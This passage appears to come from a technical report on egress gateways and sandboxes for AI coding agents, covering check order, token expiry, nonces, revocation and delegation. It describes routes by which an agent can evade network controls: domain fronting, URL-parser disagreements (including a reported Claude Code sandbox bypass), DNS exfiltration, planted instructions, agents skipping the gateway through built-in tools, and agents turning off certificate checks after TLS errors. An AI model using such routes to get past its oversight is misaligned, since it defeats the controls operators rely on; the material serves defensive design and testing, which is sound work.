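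Failing closed can stop legitimate work, which helps explain the weaker defaults. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June incident in which flows with the default setup could not start. A configuration change had made them depend on WebSocket, a protocol for two-way messages over a web connection, which the sandbox's proxy did not support. A company that tests its proxy with ordinary jobs before a change is less likely to face pressure to turn the sandbox off.

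### Testing for a second route

A company can test these barriers on machines it administers, using harmless data and its own test server. The tests should run inside the sandbox, as the agent's real work does. In Claude Code, for example, the tester has to ask the agent to run a command, because commands a person types usually run outside the sandbox.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Post a permitted comment to a test case through the proxy | It succeeds, and the proxy logs it |
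| Connect directly to the test server by name and by numeric address, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Every attempt fails |
| Look up a new name in a domain whose DNS server the company runs | The server receives no query |
| Request the metadata service, directly and through the proxy | Both attempts fail |
| Check which local sockets a program can open | Only the proxy's socket works |
| Repeat the tests from a child process and from each of the agent's tools | The results are the same |
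| Stop the proxy during a job | All outbound requests fail |
| Start a job without the sandbox software | The job stops |

The test includes a permitted comment because a broken network would also make the blocked connections fail. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* warns against accepting a single failed request as proof of isolation and recommends testing both a host name and a fixed address.

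The company should also inspect the configuration, since it can't test every destination. Inside a namespace built for this purpose, the list of network interfaces should show only loopback, and the list of routes should contain no route out of the namespace.

Logs can reveal routes that nobody thought to test. Docker's *Policies* describes a command that lists the hosts a sandbox has contacted and the requests that the policy blocked. This log covers only traffic that reached the proxy, so the company should compare it with the records of a firewall outside the machine. If the firewall recorded a connection that neither the proxy nor the host's own software made, the sandbox has another way out. The company needs to repeat the comparison and the tests after each update to the sandbox, the container image or the agent's tools, because any of these updates can open a new route.

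## What the gateway checks before it sends

When the comment for case 812 reaches the egress gateway, the gateway checks whether the comment may leave before sending it. Many faults in such gateways occur because the request they send differs from the one they approved.

### The order of the checks

```
handle(connection, request):
   1  caller = authenticate(connection)
   2  token = read the token; check the issuer's signature,
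              the audience and the expiry
   3  check the holder's proof against the request as received
   4  r = standard_form(request)    # refuse if it has two readings
   5  compare r with every field of the token
   6  ask policy about (caller, token, r)
   7  check for revocation; take one use from the count
   8  addresses = look up r.host; refuse if any is internal
   9  connect to one of those addresses; check the certificate
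  10  add the credential; send r and nothing else
  11  record the decision and the result

   if a step fails or takes too long:
      send nothing more, record the step, return a refusal
```

Steps 1 to 5 use only the request, the gateway's clock and keys it already has, so they are fast and need no network. Steps 6 and 7 may involve another machine inside the company. From step 8 on, outsiders can notice the request. With this order, the gateway does little more than check a signature before rejecting a forged token, and a request that policy forbids causes no traffic outside the company.

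The gateway applies its rules before it looks up a hostname because the DNS query itself sends data out. If it looked up every name first, an agent could leak data by putting it in the hostnames it requested, even if the gateway then refused the requests. Permit.io, which sells access-control software, describes a similar order in *HTTP Egress Proxy*. Its proxy authenticates the agent, rejects internal addresses, finds a matching rule, applies rate limits and checks policy before it contacts the destination.

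Designs differ on when to count a request. Permit.io's proxy counts before it consults policy, so a flood of requests doesn't overload the policy service. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that counts only the calls it allows, so an attacker can't use up a budget with rejected ones. A company can do both, with a flood limit near the start and the token's use count in step 7. If the gateway counted the use earlier, a request to the wrong case would use up the permission for the right one.

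The policy check covers what the issuer could not know when it signed the token, such as whether someone has since closed case 812. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, in which the gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a separate policy engine. The engine can allow the action, refuse it or require human approval. The servers' own control interface also enforces some of the policy rules. It has less context than the gateway, but an agent can't bypass it.

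The gateway writes the record last because the record includes the result. If the gateway crashes between steps 10 and 11, the comment is sent but not recorded. Writing a preliminary entry before sending prevents this.

### Sending exactly what was checked

Above all, the gateway must send exactly what it checked. When something changes after a program checks it, and the program acts on the changed version, security engineers call the fault *time of check to time of use*. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and finds this fault in permissions, files, web pages and tool descriptions. In one of those papers, combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced such flaws in agents' work only from 12% to 8%. A gateway can do better with outgoing requests because it both checks and sends them.

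The gateway reads the request once, splits it into fields and puts each field into a standard form. It checks those fields and builds the outgoing request from them, without going back to the text the agent sent.

| Part | Standard form | Reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Lower case, no final dot | Characters that a host name cannot contain |
| Port | Always stated, here 443 | More than one port |
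| Path | One way to write each character, no ".." parts | An encoded slash |
| Headers | A new set, built from a short list | Two conflicting lengths for the body |
| Body | Unchanged | JSON that repeats a field name |

The gateway has to send the body unchanged because the token contains a digest of the exact bytes a reviewer approved. If the gateway reformatted the JSON after checking the digest, it would send bytes that nobody had approved. Refusing an odd path is also safer than rewriting it, since tickets.example will read the path again and may decode it differently.

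### When two programs read one address differently

Programs differ in where they end the host name in a web address and which characters they allow in it. *Equivocal URLs* (Reynolds, Bates and Bailey, 2022) compared widely used programs that parse addresses and found that every one departed from the standards. In some cases, two programs given the same address would contact different hosts. If the gateway's filter uses one parser and its networking library uses another, the filter can approve tickets.example while the library connects to a different host.

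Claude Code's network sandbox had a fault of this kind. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the filter approved certain malformed host names because they ended in an allowed domain, but the operating system stopped reading earlier in the name and connected to a different host. The researcher Aonan Guan said the fault had been there since October 2025. Anthropic said it had found the problem itself and released a fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan reported it.

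The fix is to refuse malformed names and use one parser for both the check and the connection. *Don't mix URL parsers* (2022), a blog post by the creator of the transfer tool curl, recommends this approach. Since 2018, curl's library has let other programs use its parser, so they can read an address exactly as curl will when it connects. Sharing a parser removes disagreements but not the parser's own bugs, and the post mentions one that curl's creator had just fixed.

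### When a separate program gives the approval

A gateway may get its decision from another program, and that decision has to apply to one connection only. If the decision is just "tickets.example is allowed", a different program could use it for a different request a moment later.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, built a system for containers that ties each approval to a single connection:

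1. When a program in the container tries to connect, a small program in the Linux kernel diverts the connection to an *interceptor* outside the container. Nothing has gone to the destination yet.
2. The interceptor identifies the connection, the process and the container. It also reads up to 4 KiB of what the program wants to send.
3. It passes these details to a verifier, which runs separately and has its own signing key.
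4. The verifier signs a verdict that names this connection and includes a hash of the destination and the first bytes. The verdict expires and works once.
5. If the verdict is valid and allows the connection, the interceptor connects and sends the bytes it held back. Otherwise it resets the connection.

The system passed all 36 of its author's checks, including attempts to forge a verdict, reuse one or apply one to another connection. In tests on a single machine, it added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection, of which the policy decision took 0.024. With 16 agents running at once on two processors, the median rose to about 32 milliseconds.

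However, the system lets DNS lookups through, so a query can still reach an attacker's DNS server even when the interceptor refuses the connection. A gateway can avoid this by doing the lookup itself, in step 8.

### Names that lead inside the company

An allowed name can point to a private address, such as that of the cloud metadata service or an internal database. If a program fetches from that name, it makes a request on behalf of someone who could not reach the address directly, which is called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF).

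Asking a person to confirm the address doesn't solve the problem. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of automated security audits, reports that the coding agent Aider asked the user to confirm before it fetched a web address but never checked whether the address was internal. In the test, a project's documentation contained the metadata service's address, and Aider requested it.

The gateway therefore has to check the numeric addresses that the lookup returns. One name can have several addresses, and a gateway that checks only one may connect to another. *Security*, in Permit.io's documentation, describes a proxy that rejects the connection if any address is internal. The proxy also rejects internal addresses written directly into the request, even in unusual notations, before it makes any lookup. A company whose ticket system is on a private network has to list that address as an exception.

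Whoever controls a domain can also change the answer to a lookup, giving a public address when the gateway checks and an internal one a moment later. This is called *DNS rebinding*. If the gateway checks one answer and then passes the host name to a networking library, the library may look the name up again and connect to an address the gateway hasn't checked.

To fix this, the gateway looks up the host name once, checks every address it gets back, and connects only to one it has checked. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw) describes a production proxy that works this way. The gateway still uses the host name to check the server's certificate. If the connection fails and the gateway looks up the name again, it has to check the new addresses too.

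### Redirects

A web server can answer a request with a redirect to another address. Many libraries follow redirects automatically, and some kinds of redirect make them repeat the POST with its body. If tickets.example redirected the comment to a host that the token doesn't name, such a library would send it there, possibly with the company-support password.

The gateway should turn off automatic redirects and return the new address to the agent, which then needs a permission for it. This applies even if the redirect stays on the same host, because it could still lead to a different destination, such as /cases/813/comments on tickets.example.

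Strict handling of redirects can interrupt ordinary downloads. As agentgateway's *Egress proxy* points out, package managers often download from several hosts. A company that allows Python's package registry at pypi.org also has to allow files.pythonhosted.org, which hosts the package files.

### Connections that outlast the permission

Opening an encrypted connection takes time, so programs often keep one open and send several requests over it. A gateway that checks only when the connection opens will miss the later requests.

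Gopalakrishna tested this with three programs. One used the machine's shared copy of the encryption library OpenSSL, one had its own copy built in, and one used the encryption code that comes with the Go programming language. Each opened one connection and sent a harmless request, then a second containing a secret that looked like a card number. An early version of the system checked only the first piece of encrypted data, and the secret reached the server in all three cases. A later version checked every write on the connection, and the server received only the harmless request.

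When Permit.io's proxy relays an encrypted connection without reading it, revoking the permission doesn't stop the traffic. According to *Security*, the traffic continues until the client closes the connection or leaves it idle for too long, and a program that keeps sending never reaches the idle limit. If the proxy decrypts the connection, it checks on every request whether the permission has been revoked, but a changed rule takes effect only on the next connection.

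A gateway that can read the requests should run all the checks on each one. If it can't read them, it should close the connection when the token expires, even if the connection is still in use.

### Seeing the host name or decrypting the traffic

A gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic gets the destination from the host name the client sends, first when it requests a connection through the proxy and usually again, unencrypted, at the start of the TLS handshake. The client chooses what to send both times, so the names don't prove where the encrypted request is going.

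Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its sandbox runtime. By default, the proxy trusts the host name the client gives, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach other hosts through *domain fronting*. The client gives an allowed name in the handshake and a different one inside the encrypted request. This works because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines. A gateway that decrypts the request can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ.

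| | Host name only | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Host | As the client states it | Compared with the request itself |
| Method, path, account | Hidden | Checked |
| Body | Only its approximate size | Checked |
| Credential injection | Not possible | Possible |
| Who can read the traffic | The agent and the destination | The gateway as well |
| Extra key to protect | None | The key that signs the gateway's certificates |

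A gateway that sees only the host name should refuse the token for case 812 instead of ignoring the fields it can't check. Similarly, Permit.io's proxy can match an undecrypted connection only to a rule that covers the whole host.

When the gateway decrypts traffic, it can read source code, customers' details and any passwords the agent holds, so its logs, its memory and the key that signs its certificates become valuable targets for attackers. The gateway also has to check the destination's certificate carefully, because the agent sees only the gateway's certificate.

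Some programs also stop working. simedw sets five environment variables so that software written in different languages accepts the proxy's certificates. If one is missing, some program reports a TLS error, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. That change can end up in code the company later ships, even if it doesn't let the agent out of the sandbox. Programs that accept only one particular certificate may fail whatever the settings. Programs that log in to the destination with their own client certificate also fail, because the gateway doesn't have the certificate's private key.

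A company can limit these drawbacks by using agentgateway to decrypt traffic only to selected hosts and relay the rest unread. It could decrypt traffic to tickets.example, where the path matters, and relay downloads from a package registry. Decrypting all traffic doesn't restrict anything by itself, and agentgateway's example of full decryption comes with a warning that it permits every HTTPS destination.

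Gopalakrishna's method reads the request without breaking the encrypted connection. A kernel program copies the text as it enters the agent's encryption library, and the interceptor holds the encrypted data until a classifier has scored the copy. The agent still receives the real server's certificate, and the interceptor needs no key. However, the copy covers only the first 16 KiB of each write, and the tests used a placeholder classifier. Malicious code in the container could also pass harmless text through the library and send the real data another way. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends the method for an honest agent that reads hostile text, but not as a defense against hostile code.

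### Four requests at the gateway

Suppose the gateway decrypts traffic to tickets.example. The token c812-01 allows one comment on case 812 and expires at 14:05:00.

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:20 | Another agent presents a copy of c812-01 from a shared log | Refused at step 3 |
| 14:03:40 | The coding agent follows a planted instruction and posts to case 813 | Refused at step 5 |
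| 14:04:00 | The coding agent posts the approved comment to case 812 | Sent |
| 14:20:00 | The coding agent posts a follow-up with a new token, c812-02 | Refused at step 8 |

The copied token has a valid signature from the issuer, but the other agent doesn't have the holder's key, so it cannot sign the request. The coding agent does have that key, so its request for case 813 passes step 3. The gateway then compares /cases/813/comments with the path in the token and refuses the request because they differ. It has not yet subtracted a use from the token's count, so c812-01 still works.

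At 14:04:00 the path, account, size and digest all match. Policy allows the comment, nobody has revoked the token, and the gateway marks the single-use token as used. The lookup returns 203.0.113.20, a public address. The gateway connects to it, checks that the certificate belongs to tickets.example, adds the company-support password and sends the comment.

By 14:20:00, someone has tampered with the DNS record for tickets.example, and the name now resolves to 10.0.0.7. The new token is valid and the request matches it, but the gateway opens no connection because that address is private. Only a DNS query for a permitted name has left the company.

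### aiAuthZ: a gateway on another machine

If the gateway runs on the agent's machine, an agent that takes over the machine can change the rules. Kodathala's aiAuthZ keeps the rules, the users' keys and the real credentials on a separate host where the agent has no login.

The system ties each tool call to a person's message. The user's software computes an HMAC over the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway accepts the message only if it is at most 300 seconds old, the HMAC is correct and the nonce is new. Each later tool call must include the identifier of the latest accepted message, and it gets that user's permissions. Text in which a stranger claims to be the owner does not change those permissions.

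The gateway then checks whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are within limits, and whether the call exceeds the rate limit. The argument rules can restrict file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of what the agent writes. The gateway records each decision in a log whose entries are linked by hashes.

Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, based on a published study of agents in a live environment. The 14 models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. With the gateway, no dangerous call succeeded on any model. This follows from the setup, because the caller was never the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. But the result does show that the outcome no longer depended on the choice of model.

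The full system blocked the attacks in all nine test scenarios, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. The other five attacks used tools that the owner legitimately needed, so the gateway could stop them only by checking the requester's identity. Kodathala built the reduced version himself, so the comparison measures what parts of his design contribute, not how it performs against competing products.

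He also tested two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition. Spotlighting, the other defence in the test, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
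| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No attack succeeded even without a defence, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. All of these blocks came from a list of known payees. The identity check couldn't distinguish the planted instruction from the real task, because both ran with the same user's permissions. The planted instruction about case 813 is the same kind of attack, so stopping it would require a rule that checks the call's arguments.

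The reported decision time is at most 0.03 milliseconds, which covers only the gateway's own work. A call to another machine also needs a network round trip.

By default, aiAuthZ returns only "allow" or "deny", and the agent's own software then makes the call. A compromised agent could get approval for one address and contact another. An optional mode prevents this by having the gateway forward the call itself. Agents can also bypass the gateway through their built-in tools. In tests with two agent programs, the model used these tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala recommends disabling those tools, making the gateway the only network route, and keeping credentials in the gateway.

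### When the policy service does not answer

If the policy service is down, the gateway can't complete step 6 and should refuse to send. Gopalakrishna tested this by stopping the verifier, and the interceptor refused even a permitted destination. In another test, the verifier was running but waiting for a human decision that didn't come in time. The limit was 1,000 milliseconds, and the interceptor reset the connection after 1,001. An approval that arrived later had no effect. If late approvals counted, an attacker could delay an answer and use it after circumstances had changed.

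If the gateway fails closed, an outage of the policy service stops every agent, so a company needs more than one copy of the service. The company could also let the gateway keep recent rules for a few minutes and use them during an outage for low-risk requests, such as reading public documentation. An attacker who can cause an outage could then make the gateway use those older rules, so they should not cover anything that sends customer data.

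Each check needs its own rule for what happens when it can't run. Permit.io's rate limiter lets requests through uncounted if it can't reach its counters, and *Security* advises against treating the limiter as a security boundary. Letting requests through is reasonable when a limit only protects the service from overload. The use count on the token for case 812 is part of the permission, so the gateway must refuse to send if it can't read the count.

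### Refusals and requests for approval

A refused request may be legitimate, such as a first payment to a new recipient. The agent needs to know that the gateway refused the request and that it can ask for permission. If it sees only a broken connection, it may keep retrying or look for another way to send the data.

Existing gateways vary in how clearly they report that they have blocked a request. In one of agentgateway's modes, a blocked destination causes a TLS error that looks like a network fault. In another, the proxy returns status 404, but curl reports the status as 000 unless the user asks for detailed output. The gateway in Apache Magpie returns status 403 and a short fixed message that the host is not on the allowlist.

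A more detailed refusal would help an honest agent correct its request, but it would also help a misled agent learn the rules. aiAuthZ returns reasons such as "path_denied" with the path, so an agent that can't read the policy can still learn parts of it by trial and error. Any text the gateway copies from the request may also contain a planted instruction, which the model will read again in the refusal.

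A safer refusal contains only fixed codes and an identifier:

```
status      403
code        path_not_permitted
request     r-4471
can_ask     yes
```

When the gateway refuses a request, it keeps the details in its own log. The refusal doesn't need to link to the approval service, because the software that runs the agent already has that address in its configuration. A website could imitate a refusal and direct the agent to a false approval page. To prevent this, the gateway can mark its own refusals with a special header and remove that header from every outside response.

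The agent's software sends r-4471 to the approval service, which shows the request to the responsible employee. The employee should see the destination, action and text from the gateway's log, because the agent's explanation may repeat what an attacker wrote. When Permit.io's proxy blocks an agent whose declared task has changed sharply, it returns a link that the agent is supposed to show to the person, not open itself. Only the account that authorised the agent can lift the block. The review screen shows the task as the agent declared it, so the person has to compare it with the task they gave.

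The employee's approval should produce a new token for that one request, signed by the issuer, rather than open the connection directly. The agent then sends the request again, and the gateway repeats every check, because the policy or the DNS record may have changed while the employee was deciding.

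## Expiry, nonces and revocation

After an approval, the gateway still has to determine when to stop accepting the new token. This depends on three separate questions, each of which requires different information.

| Question | What the gateway needs | What can happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token still valid? | A clock | A forgotten token works for years |
| Has this request arrived before? | A record of earlier requests | A copied request posts the comment again |
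| Has someone withdrawn the permission? | News from the issuer | The token works until it expires |

A request can pass two of the three checks for expiry, nonce reuse and revocation but fail the third. A copied request may carry an unexpired, unrevoked token whose nonce has already been used, and a revoked token may be unused and have 50 seconds left. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that expiry and a spent budget are not revocation. To end a permission early, a company needs a separate, authenticated source of revocation information.

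### Lifetimes and clock tolerance

The issuer and the gateway run on different machines, and their clocks rarely agree exactly. Suppose the issuer signs a token for case 812 at 14:30:00 with a lifetime of 60 seconds. If the gateway's clock is three seconds behind, a token that arrives immediately seems to come from the future. A gateway therefore usually allows some tolerance. With 5 seconds on each side, it accepts the token from 14:29:55 to 14:31:05 on its own clock:

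5 + 60 + 5 = 70 seconds

The token works for 65 seconds after the issuer signs it if the issuer's and gateway's clocks agree, and for the full 70 seconds if the gateway's clock is 5 seconds behind.

An attacker who can set the gateway's clock back can revive expired tokens, so the gateway needs a trustworthy source of time. It must also ignore any time the agent supplies. Schrock's draft requires the system to read the clock once, inside the same database transaction that checks the budget, and treats a token as expired once the clock reaches its expiry time.

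A token's lifetime has to cover everything that happens from signing to sending. If the company issues the token before the agent writes the comment, 60 seconds may be too short. A queue for a shared hardware key, like the one in Sambrook and Sovio's test, can take up half of that time. The company can shorten the time between signing and sending by issuing the token only when the text is ready.

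### How long to remember a nonce

Someone who copies the whole request for case 812 has a valid token and a valid signature, so the gateway can detect the copy only if it stored the nonce from the original request.

It has to keep the nonce for as long as it might accept the copy. A request that arrives at 14:29:55 could come back at any time until 14:31:05, so the gateway must remember it for 70 seconds. At 200 requests a second, the record holds

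200 × 70 = 14,000 entries

At 32 bytes each, those nonces take up less than half a megabyte. If permissions lasted one hour, with the same tolerance, the gateway would have to remember each nonce for 3,610 seconds and store 722,000 of them at a time.

A token that works only once doesn't need a separate nonce, because the gateway can record the token's identifier. A token that allows ten comments needs a nonce in each request, since otherwise each copy of a request would use up another comment. If each request includes the time it was signed and the gateway refuses signatures older than 60 seconds, the gateway needs to keep each nonce for only 70 seconds, so the record stays small even if the token lasts an hour.

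The gateway should store a nonce only after verifying the request's signature. Otherwise anyone could fill the record of used nonces with junk, or block a legitimate request by sending its nonce first. If the record fills up, the gateway has to refuse new requests, because deleting entries early would let copies of earlier requests through.

Sequence numbers take less space. Suppose the agent numbers its requests and the highest number the gateway has received is 500. Because requests sometimes arrive out of order, the gateway keeps one bit for each of the last 64 numbers, from 437 to 500, to record whether it has been used. It accepts unused numbers in that range and anything above 500, and refuses anything below 437. This *sliding window* takes 16 bytes for each agent. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) combines such a window with timestamps and nonces. However,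 two processes that share a key also have to share a counter, or they will use the same numbers.

### When nobody stores the nonce

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, based on the action, the resource and the agent's history. Its tokens contain a random 128-bit nonce, but Fernandez states that this does not provide nonce-based replay prevention. The system doesn't record used nonces, so a second request with the same nonce looks as valid as the first.

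When an agent repeats the same action on the same resource three times within five minutes, its risk score rises by 15 points. This can turn a borderline request into a refusal, but an attacker can avoid the penalty by varying the resource. In a test with 500 payment requests that each scored 35, just below the threshold for human review, the system approved two before it began to require review. The penalty is useful for limiting runaway behaviour, but it could still allow a second comment on case 812 when the company wanted only one.

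Other parts of the same protocol do prevent reuse. Before each request, the receiver issues a random challenge that the agent must sign within 30 seconds, and deletes it after use. Fernandez calls this step stateless, but the receiver must store each challenge in order to delete it. The challenge stops only copies of the signed request, since an agent that holds the key can get a new challenge and present the same token again. Once the protocol approves an action, it issues an execution token that works only once.

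*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) states that whoever acts on signed messages must store used nonces and reject any message that reuses one. A company evaluating a product that advertises nonces should therefore ask where the product stores them and for how long.

### One record for all gateways

If the company runs ten gateways and each keeps its own record of used nonces, an attacker who has copied a request can send it to all ten. The nonce won't be in any of their records, so the same comment can appear ten times.

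A shared database solves this only if it checks for the nonce and adds it in a single step, as with a use count. Fernandez acknowledges that in his own system, two simultaneous checks can both read the old state if the database isolates transactions too weakly.

Copying records between gateways afterward doesn't prevent duplicate comments, because they have already gone out. Schrock says companies can either have all gateways that can accept a permission use one shared record, or have the permission name a single gateway. For the ticket token, the audience field could be set to gateway-3.company.example instead of egress.company.example. That avoids the shared database, but if gateway 3 fails, the agent needs a new token.

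Restarts cause a similar problem. Suppose a gateway keeps its record only in memory, sends the comment at 14:30:10, crashes, and is running again at 14:30:20. If a copy of the request arrives at 14:30:30, its token is still valid and the gateway has no record of the nonce, so it sends the comment again. The gateway can prevent this by writing each nonce to disk before it sends anything, or by refusing all requests for 70 seconds after a restart, until every token it might have seen has expired. Restoring the database from a backup is riskier, because the backup lacks the latest uses but isn't empty, so the gap is harder to notice.

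### When the connection drops

Suppose the gateway sends the comment and the connection fails before tickets.example replies. The request may have been lost, or the service may have posted the comment and its reply may have been lost. The gateway cannot distinguish between these two cases.

If the gateway treats the permission as unused, the agent may post the comment twice. If it treats the permission as used, the customer may never get an answer. A duplicate ticket comment is only embarrassing, but a duplicate payment can be expensive.

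Some actions are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting the status of case 812 to "fixed" twice is idempotent, but posting a comment twice creates two comments. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends making actions idempotent where possible. A service can do this for comments by accepting an identifier with each one and ignoring a second comment with the same identifier. The gateway can't add this protection to a service that doesn't support it.

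A retry needs two identifiers. The nonce identifies one transmission, so each retry has a new one. An *operation ID* identifies the comment the agent is trying to post, and must stay the same across retries. If the agent gets a new operation ID whenever a connection fails, the gateway can't distinguish a retry from a second comment.

### Reserve, execute, commit

Schrock's draft builds on this distinction. It covers permissions with a budget, such as USD 2,500 for supplies or, in the ticket example, ten comments. A signed token states the budget, and a shared database records what remains:

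remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Each comment then goes through these steps:

1. **Reserve.** In one transaction, the database checks that the permission is current, that nobody has withdrawn it, that the operation ID is new and that enough budget remains. It then sets one comment aside. The gateway receives a secret value that proves the reservation belongs to it, and a deadline for sending.
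2. **Enter.** Just before sending, the gateway returns to the database, which checks the secret value and the deadline and records that sending has begun.
3. **Execute.** The gateway sends the comment.
4. **Commit.** The gateway reports the outcome, and the database moves the comment from "reserved" to "consumed".

The outcome can be "executed" or "indeterminate". Indeterminate means that the gateway can't prove whether the service posted the comment. Schrock deducts a use from the budget in both cases, reasoning that losing a use is safer than allowing the same action twice.

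The database can release the reserved budget only if the gateway can use the record from the second step to prove that it never began to send the comment. If the deadline passes and the database has no record that sending began, the gateway can no longer send the comment, so the database can safely release the reservation. It still keeps the operation ID, so nobody can reuse it.

Here is how the count changes for a permission of ten comments:

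| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer registers the permission | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The gateway reserves comment A | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The service confirms A | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| The gateway reserves comment B | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The gateway crashes before sending B, and the deadline passes | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| The gateway reserves comment C | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The connection drops after the gateway starts to send C | 2 | 0 | 8 |

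If the permission allowed only one comment, comment C would use it up, and the permission couldn't cover a retry. Someone would have to check case 812 and, if the comment isn't there, ask the issuer for a new permission. The gateway could check the case itself, but reading it is a separate request that needs its own permission.

If a permission expires while the gateway is waiting for a reply, the gateway can still commit the result, because this only completes the record of a request it has already sent. The gateway cannot use the expired permission to send another request.

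The draft also addresses the problem of two helpers spending the same budget. Before the support agent can give a helper six of its ten comments, the database deducts those six from the support agent's budget. The support agent then has four left and can't give a second helper five. The drawback is that every delegation has to go through the shared database.

The database detects repeats only by operation ID, so if a misled agent submits the same comment under two IDs, both can go through as long as the budget allows. A company that wants each text to appear only once must also record the text's digest.

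The draft is an individual submission to the IETF from August 2026, marked "Experimental". Schrock reports that his team has tested its software against overspending, reuse and expired permissions, but that the software doesn't yet implement all the fields the draft requires. Nobody has built an independent version. For the scheme to be safe, the gateway must also record the start of sending before it sends the first byte. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could restore a use that the agent has already made.

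### How news of a withdrawal reaches the gateway

A company may want to withdraw a permission because an agent has behaved oddly or because someone has closed case 812. If the gateway never checks for withdrawals, the token works until it expires. If it does check, the token works only until the news arrives:

remaining use ≤ the smaller of (time until expiry, delay of the news)

Checking for revoked tokens every five minutes is almost pointless when tokens last 60 seconds, because most revoked tokens will expire before the next check.

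| Method | Delay | Load | If the source of the news fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Up to the interval, such as 30 seconds | One download per gateway per interval | The gateway has only its last list |
| Online lookup | Almost none | One query per request, here 200 a second | The gateway has to refuse every request |
| Status list | The publishing interval plus time in caches | One file that many servers can copy | The gateway has only its last copy |
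| Pushed events | Usually seconds | One message per gateway per withdrawal | The gateway hears nothing and may not notice |
| Epoch number | Depends on how the number reaches the gateway | One number per agent or group | Depends on how the number reaches the gateway |

With *polling*, each gateway regularly downloads a list of the identifiers of withdrawn tokens. The list stays short because it can drop tokens once they expire.

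In an *online lookup*, the gateway checks each token with the issuer at the time of use. This gives the most current answer, but it removes the main advantage of signed tokens, which is that a gateway can check them without contacting the issuer.

A *status list* has one bit for every token, and each token contains its position in the list. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes. Anyone can store and forward the list because the issuer signs it. But a copy can be out of date, so the list needs its own expiry time.

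With *pushed events*, the issuer notifies the gateways as soon as someone withdraws a permission. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines common messages for this, such as one that reports the end of a login session. The gateway receives nothing if the connection fails or if nobody has withdrawn a permission, so the issuer should send regular test messages to distinguish the two cases. A gateway that misses several should stop trusting its information about withdrawals. After a restart, a gateway also has to fetch the withdrawals it missed.

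An *epoch number* lets a company cancel many tokens at once. Suppose each of the coding agent's tokens contains "epoch 17". When the company suspects the agent, it raises the minimum epoch to 18, and the gateway refuses every older token, including any the company has forgotten about. The gateway has to store only one number, but the change also cancels harmless tokens. If a thousand agents share one epoch, they will all ask the issuer for new tokens at about the same time. Giving each agent its own epoch avoids this.

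Shared credentials make it even harder to withdraw access from one agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. Cancelling such a key to stop one agent also stops every other agent that uses it, which gives the organisation a reason to hesitate.

A gateway can combine these methods, for example by receiving pushed events and also polling every 30 seconds in case it missed one. As with stored policy rules, the company has to set a maximum age for this information, after which the gateway refuses requests if an outage has prevented an update.

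The delay in the table starts only when someone withdraws the permission. Someone has to notice the problem first, which may take hours. Fernandez describes the same gap for stolen signing keys. A thief can produce valid tokens from the moment of the theft until the revocation reaches the verifier, and the protocol cannot undo actions already completed by then.

### Withdrawing a permission that an agent has passed on

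When the company withdraws the support agent's token, the support agent may already have given the coding agent a narrower one. In Fernandez's protocol, the withdrawal also cancels every token descended from the withdrawn one. Schrock's draft requires the issuer to choose between two modes. In "cascade" mode, no descendant can be used to start anything new, while in "direct" mode, a token already passed on remains valid. The choice is part of the signed token, so nobody can change it later.

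Direct mode makes sense when an employee leaves and the work should continue. If the support agent has followed a planted instruction, cascade mode is safer, because the agent may have passed on permissions for the attacker's benefit.

Cascade revocation takes effect immediately only if the gateway checks every ancestor in the shared database when it reserves a use. If the gateway relies on a stored status or a pushed message instead, the withdrawal may reach it late. When a withdrawal and a reservation happen at nearly the same time, the database puts them in order. The gateway refuses the comment if the withdrawal comes first; otherwise the comment may go out, and the withdrawal affects only later ones. Every use of a descendant has to check the same ancestor, so a token with thousands of descendants can slow all of them down.

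### Permission that outlives its subtask

A permission can also remain open because nobody closed it. Suppose the company lets the coding agent download packages for ten minutes, but the installation takes two. The agent can still reach the registry for the other eight, although it no longer has a reason to. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), named after this problem, proposes PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools and ends a permission when the work that justified it ends.

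In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests:

1. A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for, and what it may never have.
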